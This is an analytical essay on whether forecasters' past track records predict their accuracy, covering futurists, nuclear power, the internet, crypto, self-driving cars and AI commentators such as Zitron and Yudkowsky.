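A project that misses its deadline can also still succeed. As Brooks recounts, SpaceX announced a large rocket called Falcon Heavy in 2011 and expected it to fly in 2013, but it hadn't flown by the start of 2018. By January 2026 it had flown 11 times, always successfully. Someone who dismissed SpaceX because of its missed deadlines would have been as surprised by Falcon 9 as Brooks was. Musk's record is a good reason to add several years to his dates, but it doesn't show which of his projects will eventually work.

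The same delay can improve Brooks's score and worsen Musk's. No cargo left for Mars in time to land before 2026, so SpaceX's date of 2022 was wrong and Brooks's "no earlier than 2026" was right. But Brooks says he was also much too optimistic, so comparing their percentages would exaggerate the difference in how well they understood the problem.

### Dan Luu's scores for futurists

Futurists are another test because they make predictions about many technologies. In 2022 Luu graded well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia. Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7 percent. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent right, and Patrick Dixon, who writes about business trends, did best with 10 percent. The others were too vague to grade or had made too few predictions that had come due.

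Kurzweil claims to have been right 86 percent of the time. According to one of his business partners, 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the rate would still be 78 percent, so counting them explains little of the gap. Most of it must come from how strictly the graders read the predictions and which ones they included. For example, Luu marked Kurzweil wrong for predicting that by the early 2000s people would use translating telephones to speak to each other in different languages.

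Luu blames a few habits for the poor scores:

- Many futurists applied one big idea to everything. Kurzweil's was that progress speeds up exponentially, and he expected this even in areas where growth was slowing.
- They knew too little about the subjects. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper but concluded that homes would have a large number of them by 2005, although he also expected cell phones to spread quickly.
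- They adjusted the facts to fit the theory. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year. The actual figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. He predicted that it would rise by more than a year every year within a decade.
- They didn't study their mistakes. They remembered the successes and used the same methods to make new predictions.

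Luu notes that these habits resemble those of Tetlock's hedgehogs. Pessimism did not help either. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When that didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Luu's check of pessimistic futurists was quick and informal, but it gives no reason to trust a skeptic more than a booster.

Kaku's result is the most relevant to whether accuracy carries over between fields. He argued that physicists are especially good at predicting the future because they helped invent radio, lasers and computers. He also interviewed more than 150 scientists and called Kurzweil's predictions preposterous. Yet in the part of his book that Luu scored, he did no better than Kurzweil. He expected ordinary microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020, partly because he thought technologies based on quantum effects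 would replace them. His knowledge of physics did not keep him from misjudging the computer industry, and may have contributed to this mistake.

The people Luu rated highly mostly wrote about their own industry. Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google, got about half of nine predictions about computing right. Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives described the future of the internet with what Luu calls uncanny accuracy, though without clear dates. Luu chose these examples from memory after finding no accurate futurists on the list, so they don't show how often insiders are right. Steve Ballmer, another Microsoft executive, wrongly insisted that the iPhone had no chance of significant market share.

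The economist Bryan Caplan had the best score, with 23 wins in 23 public bets. Luu thinks Caplan won mainly by betting against people who made extreme claims. This strategy resembles Brooks's use of "no earlier than" dates. It often works, but a forecaster who uses it will never identify a major change until it is already very likely.

### Why Karnofsky reached a kinder verdict

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reached a more favorable conclusion about three other people, the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to grade predictions from their nonfiction only. He chose these writers because they were famous for entertaining stories rather than accurate predictions, which reduces the risk of picking people who got lucky.

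The results below are for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky leaves out those that Arb called ambiguous or near misses, and calculates the share of the rest that were correct. Luu objects that near misses should count as wrong. Arb's published totals combine near misses with ambiguous cases, so the last column counts both as wrong. Luu would leave out the truly ambiguous cases, so Luu's rule would give a figure between the two percentages.

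| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Rate with all unclear cases wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The counting rule changes the rates by 3 to 10 points and leaves the order the same. It can't explain why these writers scored so much higher than Luu's futurists. Arb and Luu disagree more about what counts as a prediction. Arb marked as clearly right a passage that consisted of questions about how computers might affect professional sports, and a statement that something "may well" happen. Luu would have left both out, because nothing could have proved them wrong. A stricter reading would also turn some of Arb's correct predictions into incorrect ones, but the totals don't show how many.

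Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about a study of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, in which volunteers rated each prediction on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky notes that ratings of "false" or "weakly false" outnumbered "true" or "weakly true" by almost 3 to 1, which would make Kurzweil right about a quarter of the time. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

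Both methods have problems. Karnofsky's figure adds up all the ratings, which gives more weight to predictions that more people chose to rate. Luu's method requires near-unanimous agreement. If four people rate a prediction "true" (1) and a fifth rates it "false" (5), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Luu accepts that there are other reasonable ways to combine the ratings.

Whether strict scoring or partial credit is better depends on the purpose. A company deciding when to build a factory needs strict scoring, because a prediction that comes true ten years late could ruin it. Someone deciding whether an idea deserves attention can reasonably give partial credit. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range predictions were so unreliable that people should ignore forecasts of advanced AI, and he concluded from a success rate near 50 percent on difficult predictions that they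 were not. Comparing two people requires scores from the same grader under the same rules, so Asimov's 44 percent and Kurzweil's 7 percent don't show that Asimov was six times as accurate.

Comparisons within Arb's data avoid this problem. Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from those about its effects on the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from the totals gives a rate for the second, again excluding unclear cases.

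| Writer | What technology could do | Effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

All three writers predicted technology better than its effects, though the two groups of predictions may not have been equally difficult. Similarly, the AI Digest respondents predicted benchmark scores fairly well but badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Heinlein had the lowest rate in both columns, which may be a sign that some skill carried over from one kind of question to the other, but with only three people, this could easily be chance.

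### Grades for one team's predictions about AI

A forecaster's accuracy can vary by topic even within AI. Each edition of the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months. The report's team grades them a year later as hits, partial hits or misses. In July 2026 the team published results by topic for its predictions from 2018 to 2024, giving half credit for partial hits.

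| Topic | Predictions | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Research | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

The team did best on industry, which covers products, adoption and what companies would do. It did worst on investment and geopolitics, where it often predicted specific deals that never happened. It scored 38 percent in each of these two categories, but each had only four predictions, and counting one partial hit as a full hit would raise either score to 50 percent. Still, the results give some reason to check what kind of question a commentator has been right about, since a good record on AI products may not extend to AI investment.

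In many of its misses, the team predicted a development too early. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. The team defends the strict deadline, arguing that it must be possible to judge a forecast wrong by a set date.

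The team grades its own predictions, and its newest score depends heavily on how partial hits are counted. Of the ten predictions it made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. That is a score of 20 percent if only full hits count and 45 percent if partial hits get half credit. The team publishes a reason for every grade, so readers can apply the same rule to another forecaster and compare the two.

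## What do past calls on nuclear power, the internet, crypto and self-driving cars say about AI?

Being right about a technology can mean several different things. The State of AI Report's team did better on products than on investment, and the AI Digest respondents predicted benchmark scores much better than revenue. A prediction about a technology usually answers one of five questions:

- Does it work?
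- What will it cost?
- How fast will it spread?
- What will its companies or assets be worth?
- What will it do to society?

A person can easily be right on one question about a technology and wrong on another, even though the answers affect one another, as when a lower price helps a technology spread faster, which it usually does. Someone who predicted in 1999 that everybody would soon shop online, and so bought shares in a typical online shop, was right about how the internet would spread but probably lost money.

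The predictions below concern four technologies that often come up in arguments about AI. They aren't a fair sample, because most are famous for failing badly, and nobody has counted the ordinary predictions from the same years that came true. So they can't show how often experts are right, or how well accuracy carries over from one technology to another. But they show how predictions fail, which helps in deciding whether an old mistake is relevant to AI.

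### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a group of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Defenders of the nuclear industry later argued that he meant fusion, which the commission was studying in secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found no evidence of this in Strauss's papers. According to the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, Strauss repeated the prediction a few days later when reporters asked him about ordinary reactors, and said he hoped to live to see it.

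Electric companies disagreed. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea a myth, because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill, and customers would still have to pay for power stations and wires even if fuel were free. Recognizing this required some knowledge of a utility's accounts, not nuclear physics. Strauss had also told the writers that he was speaking for himself, and the AEC's own economic studies were less optimistic, so the famous phrase is poor evidence of what nuclear experts believed.

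The official forecasts of nuclear capacity are better evidence because they include numbers and dates. The table gives them in gigawatts, where one gigawatt is about the output of a large reactor. The 1967 forecast comes from Resources, and the 1972 forecast comes from Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published both world forecasts.

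| Forecast | Target year | Forecast capacity | Actual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1967 (United States) | 1980 | 120–170 | a little over 50 |
| AEC, 1972 (United States) | 2000 | 825–1,500 | 98 |
| IAEA, about 1980 (world) | 2000 | 1,030–1,650 | about 350 |
| IAEA, 2008 (world) | 2030 | 473–748 | 377 at the end of 2024 |

The AEC had been raising its forecasts for years, and the top of each range tended to become the bottom of the next. Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, but they later canceled many of these orders, and by 1994 they had not completed any reactor ordered after 1973. Anyone who extrapolated from the orders would have badly overestimated how many reactors the country would have.

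The reactors themselves worked. In 1993 the country's 109 reactors generated 21 percent of its electricity, and they had become more reliable over the previous decade. A physicist who promised in 1950 that fission could power cities was right, even though the 1972 forecast was at least eight times the actual figure.

The IAEA's 2008 forecast will probably fail too. Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* reports that, besides the 377 gigawatts in operation at the end of 2024, about 64 were under construction and 20 were in suspended operation. Even if all of those were running by 2030 and no reactor closed, the total would be about 461 gigawatts, below the bottom of the forecast's range. New projects would have to start and finish unusually quickly to make up the difference. The same kind of error lasted for decades, but the technology, the question and many of the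 obstacles also stayed the same.

Critics of the industry did much better on cost. *Unmasking the Myth Brokers* (Komanoff, 1986) collects forecasts of the ratio of nuclear to coal plant construction costs. Because nuclear fuel is cheaper, a nuclear plant could cost 1.2 to 1.4 times as much to build as a coal plant and still produce electricity at the same overall cost. One of the forecasts was Komanoff's own, from a study that became a book in 1981.

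| Forecaster | Nuclear construction cost divided by coal |
|---|---|
| Bechtel (reactor builder), after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident | 1.25 |
| National Academy of Sciences committee | 1.0–1.25 |
| US Department of Energy, 1980 | 1.5 at most |
| Sargent & Lundy (engineering firm), 1982 | under 1.5 |
| Komanoff | 1.75–2.65 |
| **Actual average for plants built in the 1980s** | **2.0–2.5** |

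Komanoff started from the costs of finished plants and saw that nuclear costs were rising faster than coal costs. The government's estimates came from engineers who designed an imaginary plant, added up the labor and materials, and allowed 10 to 15 percent for surprises. But from the early 1970s, the cost of new plants rose about 14 percent a year after inflation, a rate that doubles costs in a little over five years. The main causes were stricter safety rules and poor construction management.

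Komanoff graded his own forecast, which makes its success less impressive. His range was also wide, though even its low end was above every other forecast in the table. In *Two views of the comparative escalation*, Doan Phung objected that critics like Komanoff ignored rising costs throughout the economy. That objection has little force against a ratio of nuclear to coal costs, because general inflation makes coal plants more expensive too.

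Komanoff was right about what reactors would cost, but he later changed his mind about whether they were worth it. In 1979 he told an anti-nuclear rally in Washington that nuclear power in the United States was finished, and he thought conservation, wind and solar power could replace it. Komanoff (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, now supports building more reactors, partly because he thinks renewable energy can't do the job alone.

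He and James Boucher now forecast that future US reactors will cost an average of $8,200 per kilowatt or less, about half the cost of the two most recent ones, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In 1986 he warned that anyone who predicted reactors much cheaper than the last ones must fully justify the prediction. His justification now is that Vogtle's owner managed the project badly. His earlier success is some reason to take the new forecast seriously, because he is again predicting reactor costs from the same kind of data. But 45 years have passed, and he is now predicting that costs will fall rather than rise.

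### The internet

In February 1995 Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had been online for two decades, wrote a Newsweek column that people still quote as a classic mistake. Elon University, which keeps a database of early internet predictions, quotes his claims that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher and no computer network would change the way government works. He was largely wrong about newspapers and right about CD-ROMs, and his claim about government is still debatable.

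Poynter (2015) reports that Stoll also scoffed at the idea of buying books over the internet. He was more accurate about the internet's effects on society. A passage in Gizmodo's *The Internet?* compares it to citizens band radio, with its harassment and anonymous threats, and says that few people listen when nearly everyone is shouting. Stoll knew the internet's faults from using it, but he seems to have given too little thought to how many of them people would tolerate or engineers would fix.

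Bob Metcalfe knew even more about networks, having co-invented Ethernet, a standard way of connecting computers. According to Elon University, he predicted in December 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. One of his eleven reasons, which Elon also quotes, was capacity. The network was already overloaded at times, and he thought flat-rate pricing could never pay for the equipment it would need to keep growing.

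In April 1997 Metcalfe ate the column in front of about 1,000 people. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) explains that he had been waiting for a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours. In the largest outage of 1996, at the internet provider AOL, users lost 118 million hours, about 12 percent of that. He apologized but still thought internet providers needed to cooperate more.

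Metcalfe had identified a real obstacle, but he was wrong to assume it would stop the internet from growing. Companies funded and built more capacity. He told the podcast ACM ByteCast (2023) that video now made up 82 percent of internet traffic, a use the network's designers had never planned for.

The economist Paul Krugman made the most famous wrong prediction about the internet. He wrote that its growth would slow drastically because "most people have nothing to say to each other", and that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Snopes traces the prediction to his article "Why Most Economists' Predictions Are Wrong" in the June 10, 1998 issue of Red Herring. Econlib (2010) notes that Krugman was also wrong about productivity growth and inflation in the same article.

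Paul Krugman's internet prediction covered how fast the technology would spread and how it would affect the economy. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* gives the first part a zero but defends the second. But Econlib (2014) quotes Krugman admitting he was wrong to doubt a coming productivity boom.

Other skeptics, including Metcalfe, made predictions about share prices. Another of his reasons, according to Elon University, was that investors would suddenly notice in January 1996 how little money the internet was making. Many noticed only in 2000, after the Nasdaq index, which consists largely of technology shares, had risen almost fivefold. Even at its lowest point after the crash, in October 2002, the index was slightly higher than when Metcalfe wrote, so an investor who sold at his warning would not have gained from being right about the bubble.

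The fund manager Jeremy Grantham avoided technology shares in the late 1990s because he thought they were overpriced. Many clients left his firm, GMO, while prices were still rising, but the crash proved him right. His prediction was about the companies' value, so it could be correct even though the internet kept spreading after the crash.

### Crypto

People used past predictions about the internet to discredit views on crypto before they used predictions about crypto to discredit views on AI. In *Technology Predictions*, Chris Dixon (2013), writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quotes Stoll's column and remarks that people were expressing similar skepticism about robotics, 3D printing and Bitcoin. Business Insider's *Paul Krugman Responds To All The People* describes how critics passed around the fax machine quotation to discredit Krugman's doubts about Bitcoin, as if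 one wrong prediction were enough to dismiss them.

Both arguments leave out the skeptics who were right about other technologies. They also move from predicting adoption to predicting price. Stoll and Krugman underestimated how many people would use the internet, and that mistake is weak evidence about what a bitcoin will be worth.

Price and use diverged more in crypto than in the other cases. Bitcoin cost less than $200 when Dixon wrote, and it first passed $100,000 in December 2024. People who expected the price to rise were right in the long run, despite several crashes. But Bitcoin never became a common way to pay for things, its original purpose. Brooks was right in 2017 that few people used Bitcoin as intended, but the fall to $200 that he almost predicted has not happened.

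The critics were right about many crypto companies, such as FTX, and about most of the NFT market. But crypto has also found some uses. Stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency like the dollar, became important enough for the United States to pass its first law on them in 2025. So being "wrong about crypto" could mean very different mistakes, such as trusting FTX, expecting Bitcoin to go to zero or thinking shops would soon accept it everywhere.

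Being wrong about the internet can also lead someone to overcorrect. Boynton (2025), in *I said the Internet would never work*, recalls studying online commerce as an accounting student in the mid-1990s and concluding that it had no future. Crypto looked similar to him when he came across it in 2017, so he founded an investment firm to avoid repeating the mistake. He argues that crypto is still at an early stage because about 6.8 percent of people owned any at the end of 2024, just as less than 7 percent of the world was online at the time of the dot-com crash.

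The comparison is weak, and Boynton has money at stake. The share of people who use something today doesn't show how many will use it later. The internet's share had roughly doubled in the two years before the crash, while Bitcoin was already almost sixteen years old at the end of 2024. Owning a coin in the hope that its price will rise also differs from using a network every day.

### Self-driving cars

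Hiltzik writes in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* that until 2017, carmakers, software developers and Uber were predicting self-driving cars by 2022 at the latest. They and Elon Musk missed their dates, while Brooks's much later dates held up well. Brooks points out that people at first expected to own a self-driving car. The term now mostly refers to taxis. In January 2026 nobody could yet buy the self-driving car originally promised, but Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities.

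The skeptics' success also depended on when people checked. At the start of 2024 they seemed right. Officials had ordered the cars of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, off the streets, and Waymo was costing its owner a lot of money. General Motors closed Cruise that December. Yet within weeks Brooks was hedging his own prediction about driverless taxis because of Waymo. Skeptics were right if they said in 2017 that the companies would miss their deadlines, but probably wrong if they predicted that driverless taxis would never work.

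The cost is still uncertain. Brooks thinks profits will depend on how often the cars need human help. Waymo employs remote workers and also pays people about $20 a time, through an app called Honk, for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

### What the same people said about AI

Krugman wrote in a newsletter that AI's economic effects might be large but would probably take longer to appear than many people expect, and several readers replied with his 1998 quotation about the internet. That objection is fairer here than it was against his views on Bitcoin, because his internet and AI predictions both concern how soon a form of computing will affect the economy, and the internet prediction was too pessimistic. Even so, his AI prediction has held up so far, since Todd found little effect on growth and employment.

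Metcalfe was more cautious about AI than he had been about the internet. In June 2023 he told ACM ByteCast that AI had "popped four or five times" since the 1960s and that it "might break through this time", a prediction that can't be scored because of the word "might". He thought the earlier booms had ended because AI ran out of data, which the internet could now supply. He still saw shortages of computing power and connections, estimating that the human brain has about a thousand times as many connections as GPT-4. In both 1995 and 2023 he looked for the resource in short supply, but in 2023 he did not predict that a shortage would end the boom.

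Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later Dixon's firm, has been enthusiastic about the internet, crypto and AI. In June 2023 the crypto analyst Noelle Acheson praised his 2014 essay on Bitcoin for discussing its risks as well as its potential, but found his new essay on AI cringeworthy. She objected, among other things, to his claim that AI would reduce deaths in war, because people had once made similar promises about the internet. Andreessen's success with Netscape is good evidence that he recognized how fast the internet could spread, but much weaker evidence that he is right about war, which is a question about society.

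Acheson also compared the excitement about AI with the excitement about crypto in 2016 and 2017, and expected AI to disappoint people before it had a considerable impact. The two booms shared some investors and a style of promotion, but the comparison was a poor guide to what AI would do next, because AI companies' revenue and their systems' test scores have since grown faster than most forecasters expected.

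Brooks drew a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Hiltzik reports that Brooks compared the hubris about those cars in 2018 with the hubris about ChatGPT in 2023. In January 2024 he warned that another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding collapse, might be close. Instead, AI systems later solved nearly all of the FrontierMath problems. He had only said that a winter might come, so he wasn't strictly wrong, but a reader who trusted the warning because of his record on cars would have been badly misled.

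Some investors who foresaw earlier crashes have warned about AI shares. Grantham told clients in March 2024 that AI had caused a bubble, but he compared it to railroads and the internet, which transformed the economy after their bubbles burst. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, disclosed bets against the AI companies Nvidia and Palantir in November 2025. Both times, Burry was judging whether investors were paying too much, although mortgages are not a technology. Neither investor's record helps much in predicting what AI systems will be able to do.

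Molly White, a crypto critic, also separated the questions. She surprised readers by calling AI tools useful, but still doubted that they were worth their costs.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Christina Wodtke, who wrote that the people who built the early web had rejected blockchain and dismissed NFTs but were now excitedly writing programs with AI. She took this as a sign that AI had real value, though she acknowledged that its boom had the usual bad actors and inflated claims.

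Wodtke's observation is in one respect more persuasive than a list of correct predictions, because the people she describes had rejected crypto and accepted AI, so they weren't simply for or against everything new. They had also tried AI on work they knew well, so their approval is good evidence that it works for programming. But Wodtke didn't count the veterans who bought crypto or disliked AI. Her joke that those who rejected crypto had missed out on getting rich also shows that being right about a technology's usefulness doesn't help predict its price.

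David Clark, who oversaw the rules internet computers use to communicate as the internet's chief protocol architect from 1981 to 1989, is more worried. In *AI and the Internet with MIT CSAIL Senior Research Scientist David Clark* (Woods, 2026), he calls the AI wave an echo of the 1980s and suggests that "maybe we need to slow things down and think a bit". He and Wodtke's programmers could both be right, since a technology can work well and still cause harm if people adopt it too quickly.

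### When an old prediction is a fair guide to AI

An old prediction is most useful for judging a new one when both answer the same one of the five questions. Grantham's success with internet shares is a reason to listen to him on AI shares, but not on whether AI will be able to do a lawyer's job. Sometimes two questions are related closely enough that a good record on one counts a little towards the other. Rising costs helped to stop utilities from ordering reactors, so someone who understood the costs was better placed to predict how many would be built. Metcalfe, who now works on geothermal energy, likewise argues that people won't adopt it on a large scale until it is cheap. Someone with a good record on the price of computing may therefore have useful views on how fast AI will spread.

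The two questions should also share a bottleneck, the obstacle that most limits progress. The table pairs each of the four technologies with an AI question it might help answer.

| Technology | Main bottleneck | AI question with a similar bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Large construction projects under changing rules | How quickly can companies build data centers and power stations? |
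| Internet | Network capacity | How quickly will computing power for AI grow? |
| Crypto | Little everyday need for the product | Will customers keep paying for a new AI product? |
| Self-driving cars | Rare but dangerous situations | When can AI do risky work without supervision? |

People can reasonably dispute these matches, and a technology may have several bottlenecks. But the choice of match matters, because some obstacles are much easier to remove than others. Internet companies could buy more capacity, and the collapse Metcalfe predicted never came. Spending more on reactors didn't make them cheap. A chatbot's user can check a doubtful answer before relying on it, but a self-driving car's mistake may cause an accident before the passenger can catch it. Brooks's record on cars is therefore more relevant to when a robot will care for an elderly person without supervision than to when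 a chatbot will solve a hard mathematical problem.

Small errors in a growth rate compound into large ones over long periods. Suppose the use of an AI product grows by 30 percent a year and a forecaster expects 50 percent. After one year the forecast is too high by about 15 percent, since 1.5/1.3 is about 1.15. After ten years it is too high by a factor of (1.5/1.3)¹⁰, or about 4.2. The AEC's forecasts were also further off over a longer period. The middle of its 1967 range, for 13 years ahead, was too high by a factor of about three, while its 1972 forecast, for 28 years ahead, was too high by a factor of eight to fifteen. Being right about next year's AI systems is therefore limited evidence that a forecaster will be right about the 2040s.

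A longer deadline makes some predictions more likely to come true. Metcalfe was wrong that investors would lose faith in January 1996, but he would have been right if he had said "within five years". A person who predicts an AI crash without giving a date can't be proved wrong for a long time, so an eventual crash would be weak evidence of skill.

Among these cases, the closest match is between deadlines for self-driving cars and deadlines for robots that work unsupervised around people. Both depend on when a machine will handle rare situations safely enough to be left alone, and companies often promise both kinds of machine within about five years. An executive who badly missed a deadline for self-driving cars deserves less trust on a deadline for robots. A wrong prediction about the price of Bitcoin is almost irrelevant to how much to trust someone on either deadline.

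## Did AI commentators' earlier records predict how right they were about AI?

So far, Ed Zitron's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier records have been poor guides to their accuracy about AI. Zitron was right about some of the weakest parts of the crypto market, but nearly all of his AI predictions that Luu scored were wrong. Yudkowsky came out ahead in a bet about AI and mathematics, despite having been wrong about nanotechnology.

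Two people are too few to show that track records don't carry over, and critics or admirers picked many of their predictions that people quote. Commentators who expected fast progress in AI are even harder to use as a test, because the records people cite for them are mostly about AI.

### Ed Zitron on AI systems and AI companies

Zitron's crypto record is a list of correct calls he compiled himself. It shows that he recognized some bad businesses before they failed, but not how many healthy ones he also attacked.

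Luu scored his AI predictions in 2026 after seeing a Reddit post that listed some of his worst. Because the post might have been biased, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without specifying failures or successes. Luu then checked the articles ChatGPT linked to, rejected some of its interpretations and dropped predictions that couldn't be proven wrong. This is better than letting a critic choose the predictions, but it isn't a random sample. A chatbot may be more likely to list the most debated predictions, which are often the bad ones.

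Luu has written since 2015 that people underestimate AI's ability to replace workers, but was just as harsh on Kurzweil, who made the opposite mistake. Luu also expects the post to contain errors and has already corrected one about which OpenAI model Zitron meant.

In 2024 Zitron argued that AI systems had nearly stopped improving. One reason he gave was that hallucinations, the false statements AI systems present as fact, were already as rare as they were going to get. Luu replies that people can work around mistakes even if the model keeps making them. For example, a program can ask the model for code, test it and try again if the code fails. If the model gets the code right 60 percent of the time, each attempt is independent and the tests catch every failure, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 percent.

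In January 2026 Zitron said models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". During that year, the best score on OSWorld, the AI Digest survey's test of computer use, had risen from 24.5 to 72.6 percent. Luu notes that in mid-2026 Zitron did admit to limited improvement.

His financial predictions were no more accurate. In a November 2024 talk, he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that companies like Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. The table uses Luu's figures.

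| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion | $403 billion | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | 17% | 18% |

Zitron also called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini app "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini had 750 million by the end of 2025. He wrote that Cursor, an AI coding tool, had no realistic buyer, but it later sold for $60 billion.

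Some of the errors were in arithmetic. Zitron estimated that Anthropic had earned $3.6 billion in 2025, which seemed to show that something was wrong with the company's own figures. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked the spreadsheet behind the estimate and found that Zitron had left out ten days in February, counted ten days in March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. Once Lee fixed these mistakes, the discrepancy went away.

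Zitron's crypto record should have been most useful for judging AI companies' finances, but he was wrong about those too. In the talk about Meta and Google, he inferred that trouble with one product, such as Google's search engine, meant trouble for the whole company, which may explain his mistake. That inference is often safe for a crypto company, which may have only one token or exchange, but Google can lose ground in search and still grow through YouTube and cloud computing.

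Zitron's score also depends heavily on which predictions a grader counts. The Reddit post marked him wrong for saying that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. According to Luu, Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this prediction out of the scoring because it was almost certain to come true.

Including many safe predictions can make a bad forecaster look excellent. Suppose a commentator makes 95 safe predictions and 5 bold ones, giving each a 99 percent chance, and all the safe ones come true but all the bold ones fail. The commentator's Brier score is (95 × 0.0001 + 5 × 0.9801)/100, or about 0.05, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.

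In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, Zitron says he has thought through every point he makes and that his thoroughness frustrates people who don't do thorough work. He answers his critics in general but doesn't address particular predictions. Some of his defenders say he is just early. That could still prove true of a crash in AI companies' value, though a crash wouldn't make him right that the systems had stopped improving. Several of his forecasts are still open, but he has written that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu finds that he has made fewer dated predictions since.

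### Yudkowsky's failed forecasts

Yudkowsky has the opposite reputation, as someone who expects too much from technology. Along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he did more than anyone to develop and spread the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. By 2022 he was saying that this was almost certain to happen. That year Ben Garfinkel argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage.

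Two of the predictions Garfinkel cites clearly failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel thinks fear of nanotechnology was a large part of the reason for founding the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first wanted to build a superintelligence in time to prevent the disaster.

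A third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement using a deep insight to write an AI that could improve its own code and quickly become vastly more powerful. Hanson thought progress would depend more on computing power and on the knowledge a system had accumulated. Garfinkel believes the years since have favored Hanson. The case for Hanson's view looks stronger now, since Matthews reports that AI infrastructure spending was on track to reach $650 to $700 billion in 2026, far more than a few programmers could spend.

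Hanson also made mistakes. He praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into computers by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Yudkowsky's defenders add that one fairly simple kind of program turned out to work in many fields, which they say is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to what Hanson did. Both men were partly right about how AI would develop, so a grader could judge either one more accurate depending on which predictions were scored.

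### Were the examples fair?

Many readers objected that Garfinkel had picked only failures. He had already called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought a one-sided list was acceptable because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. Such a list can show that someone has made serious mistakes, which is useful if admirers believe otherwise, but not how often the person is wrong.

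Readers also objected that the clearest misses were more than twenty years old. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he finished the essay on nanotechnology, and he tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. He had also called his date for superhuman AI "only a guess". Garfinkel answered that the old fear closely resembled the current one. In both cases, Yudkowsky was unusually confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and he devoted his career to preventing it.

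A failed prediction stays on a person's track record even if they disown it, but it may be less relevant if they have changed the method that produced it. Garfinkel couldn't find anywhere that Yudkowsky explained what the nanotechnology mistake had taught him about forecasting AI. Yudkowsky has written about his errors from those years, but mostly about why he took so long to worry that AI itself would be dangerous.

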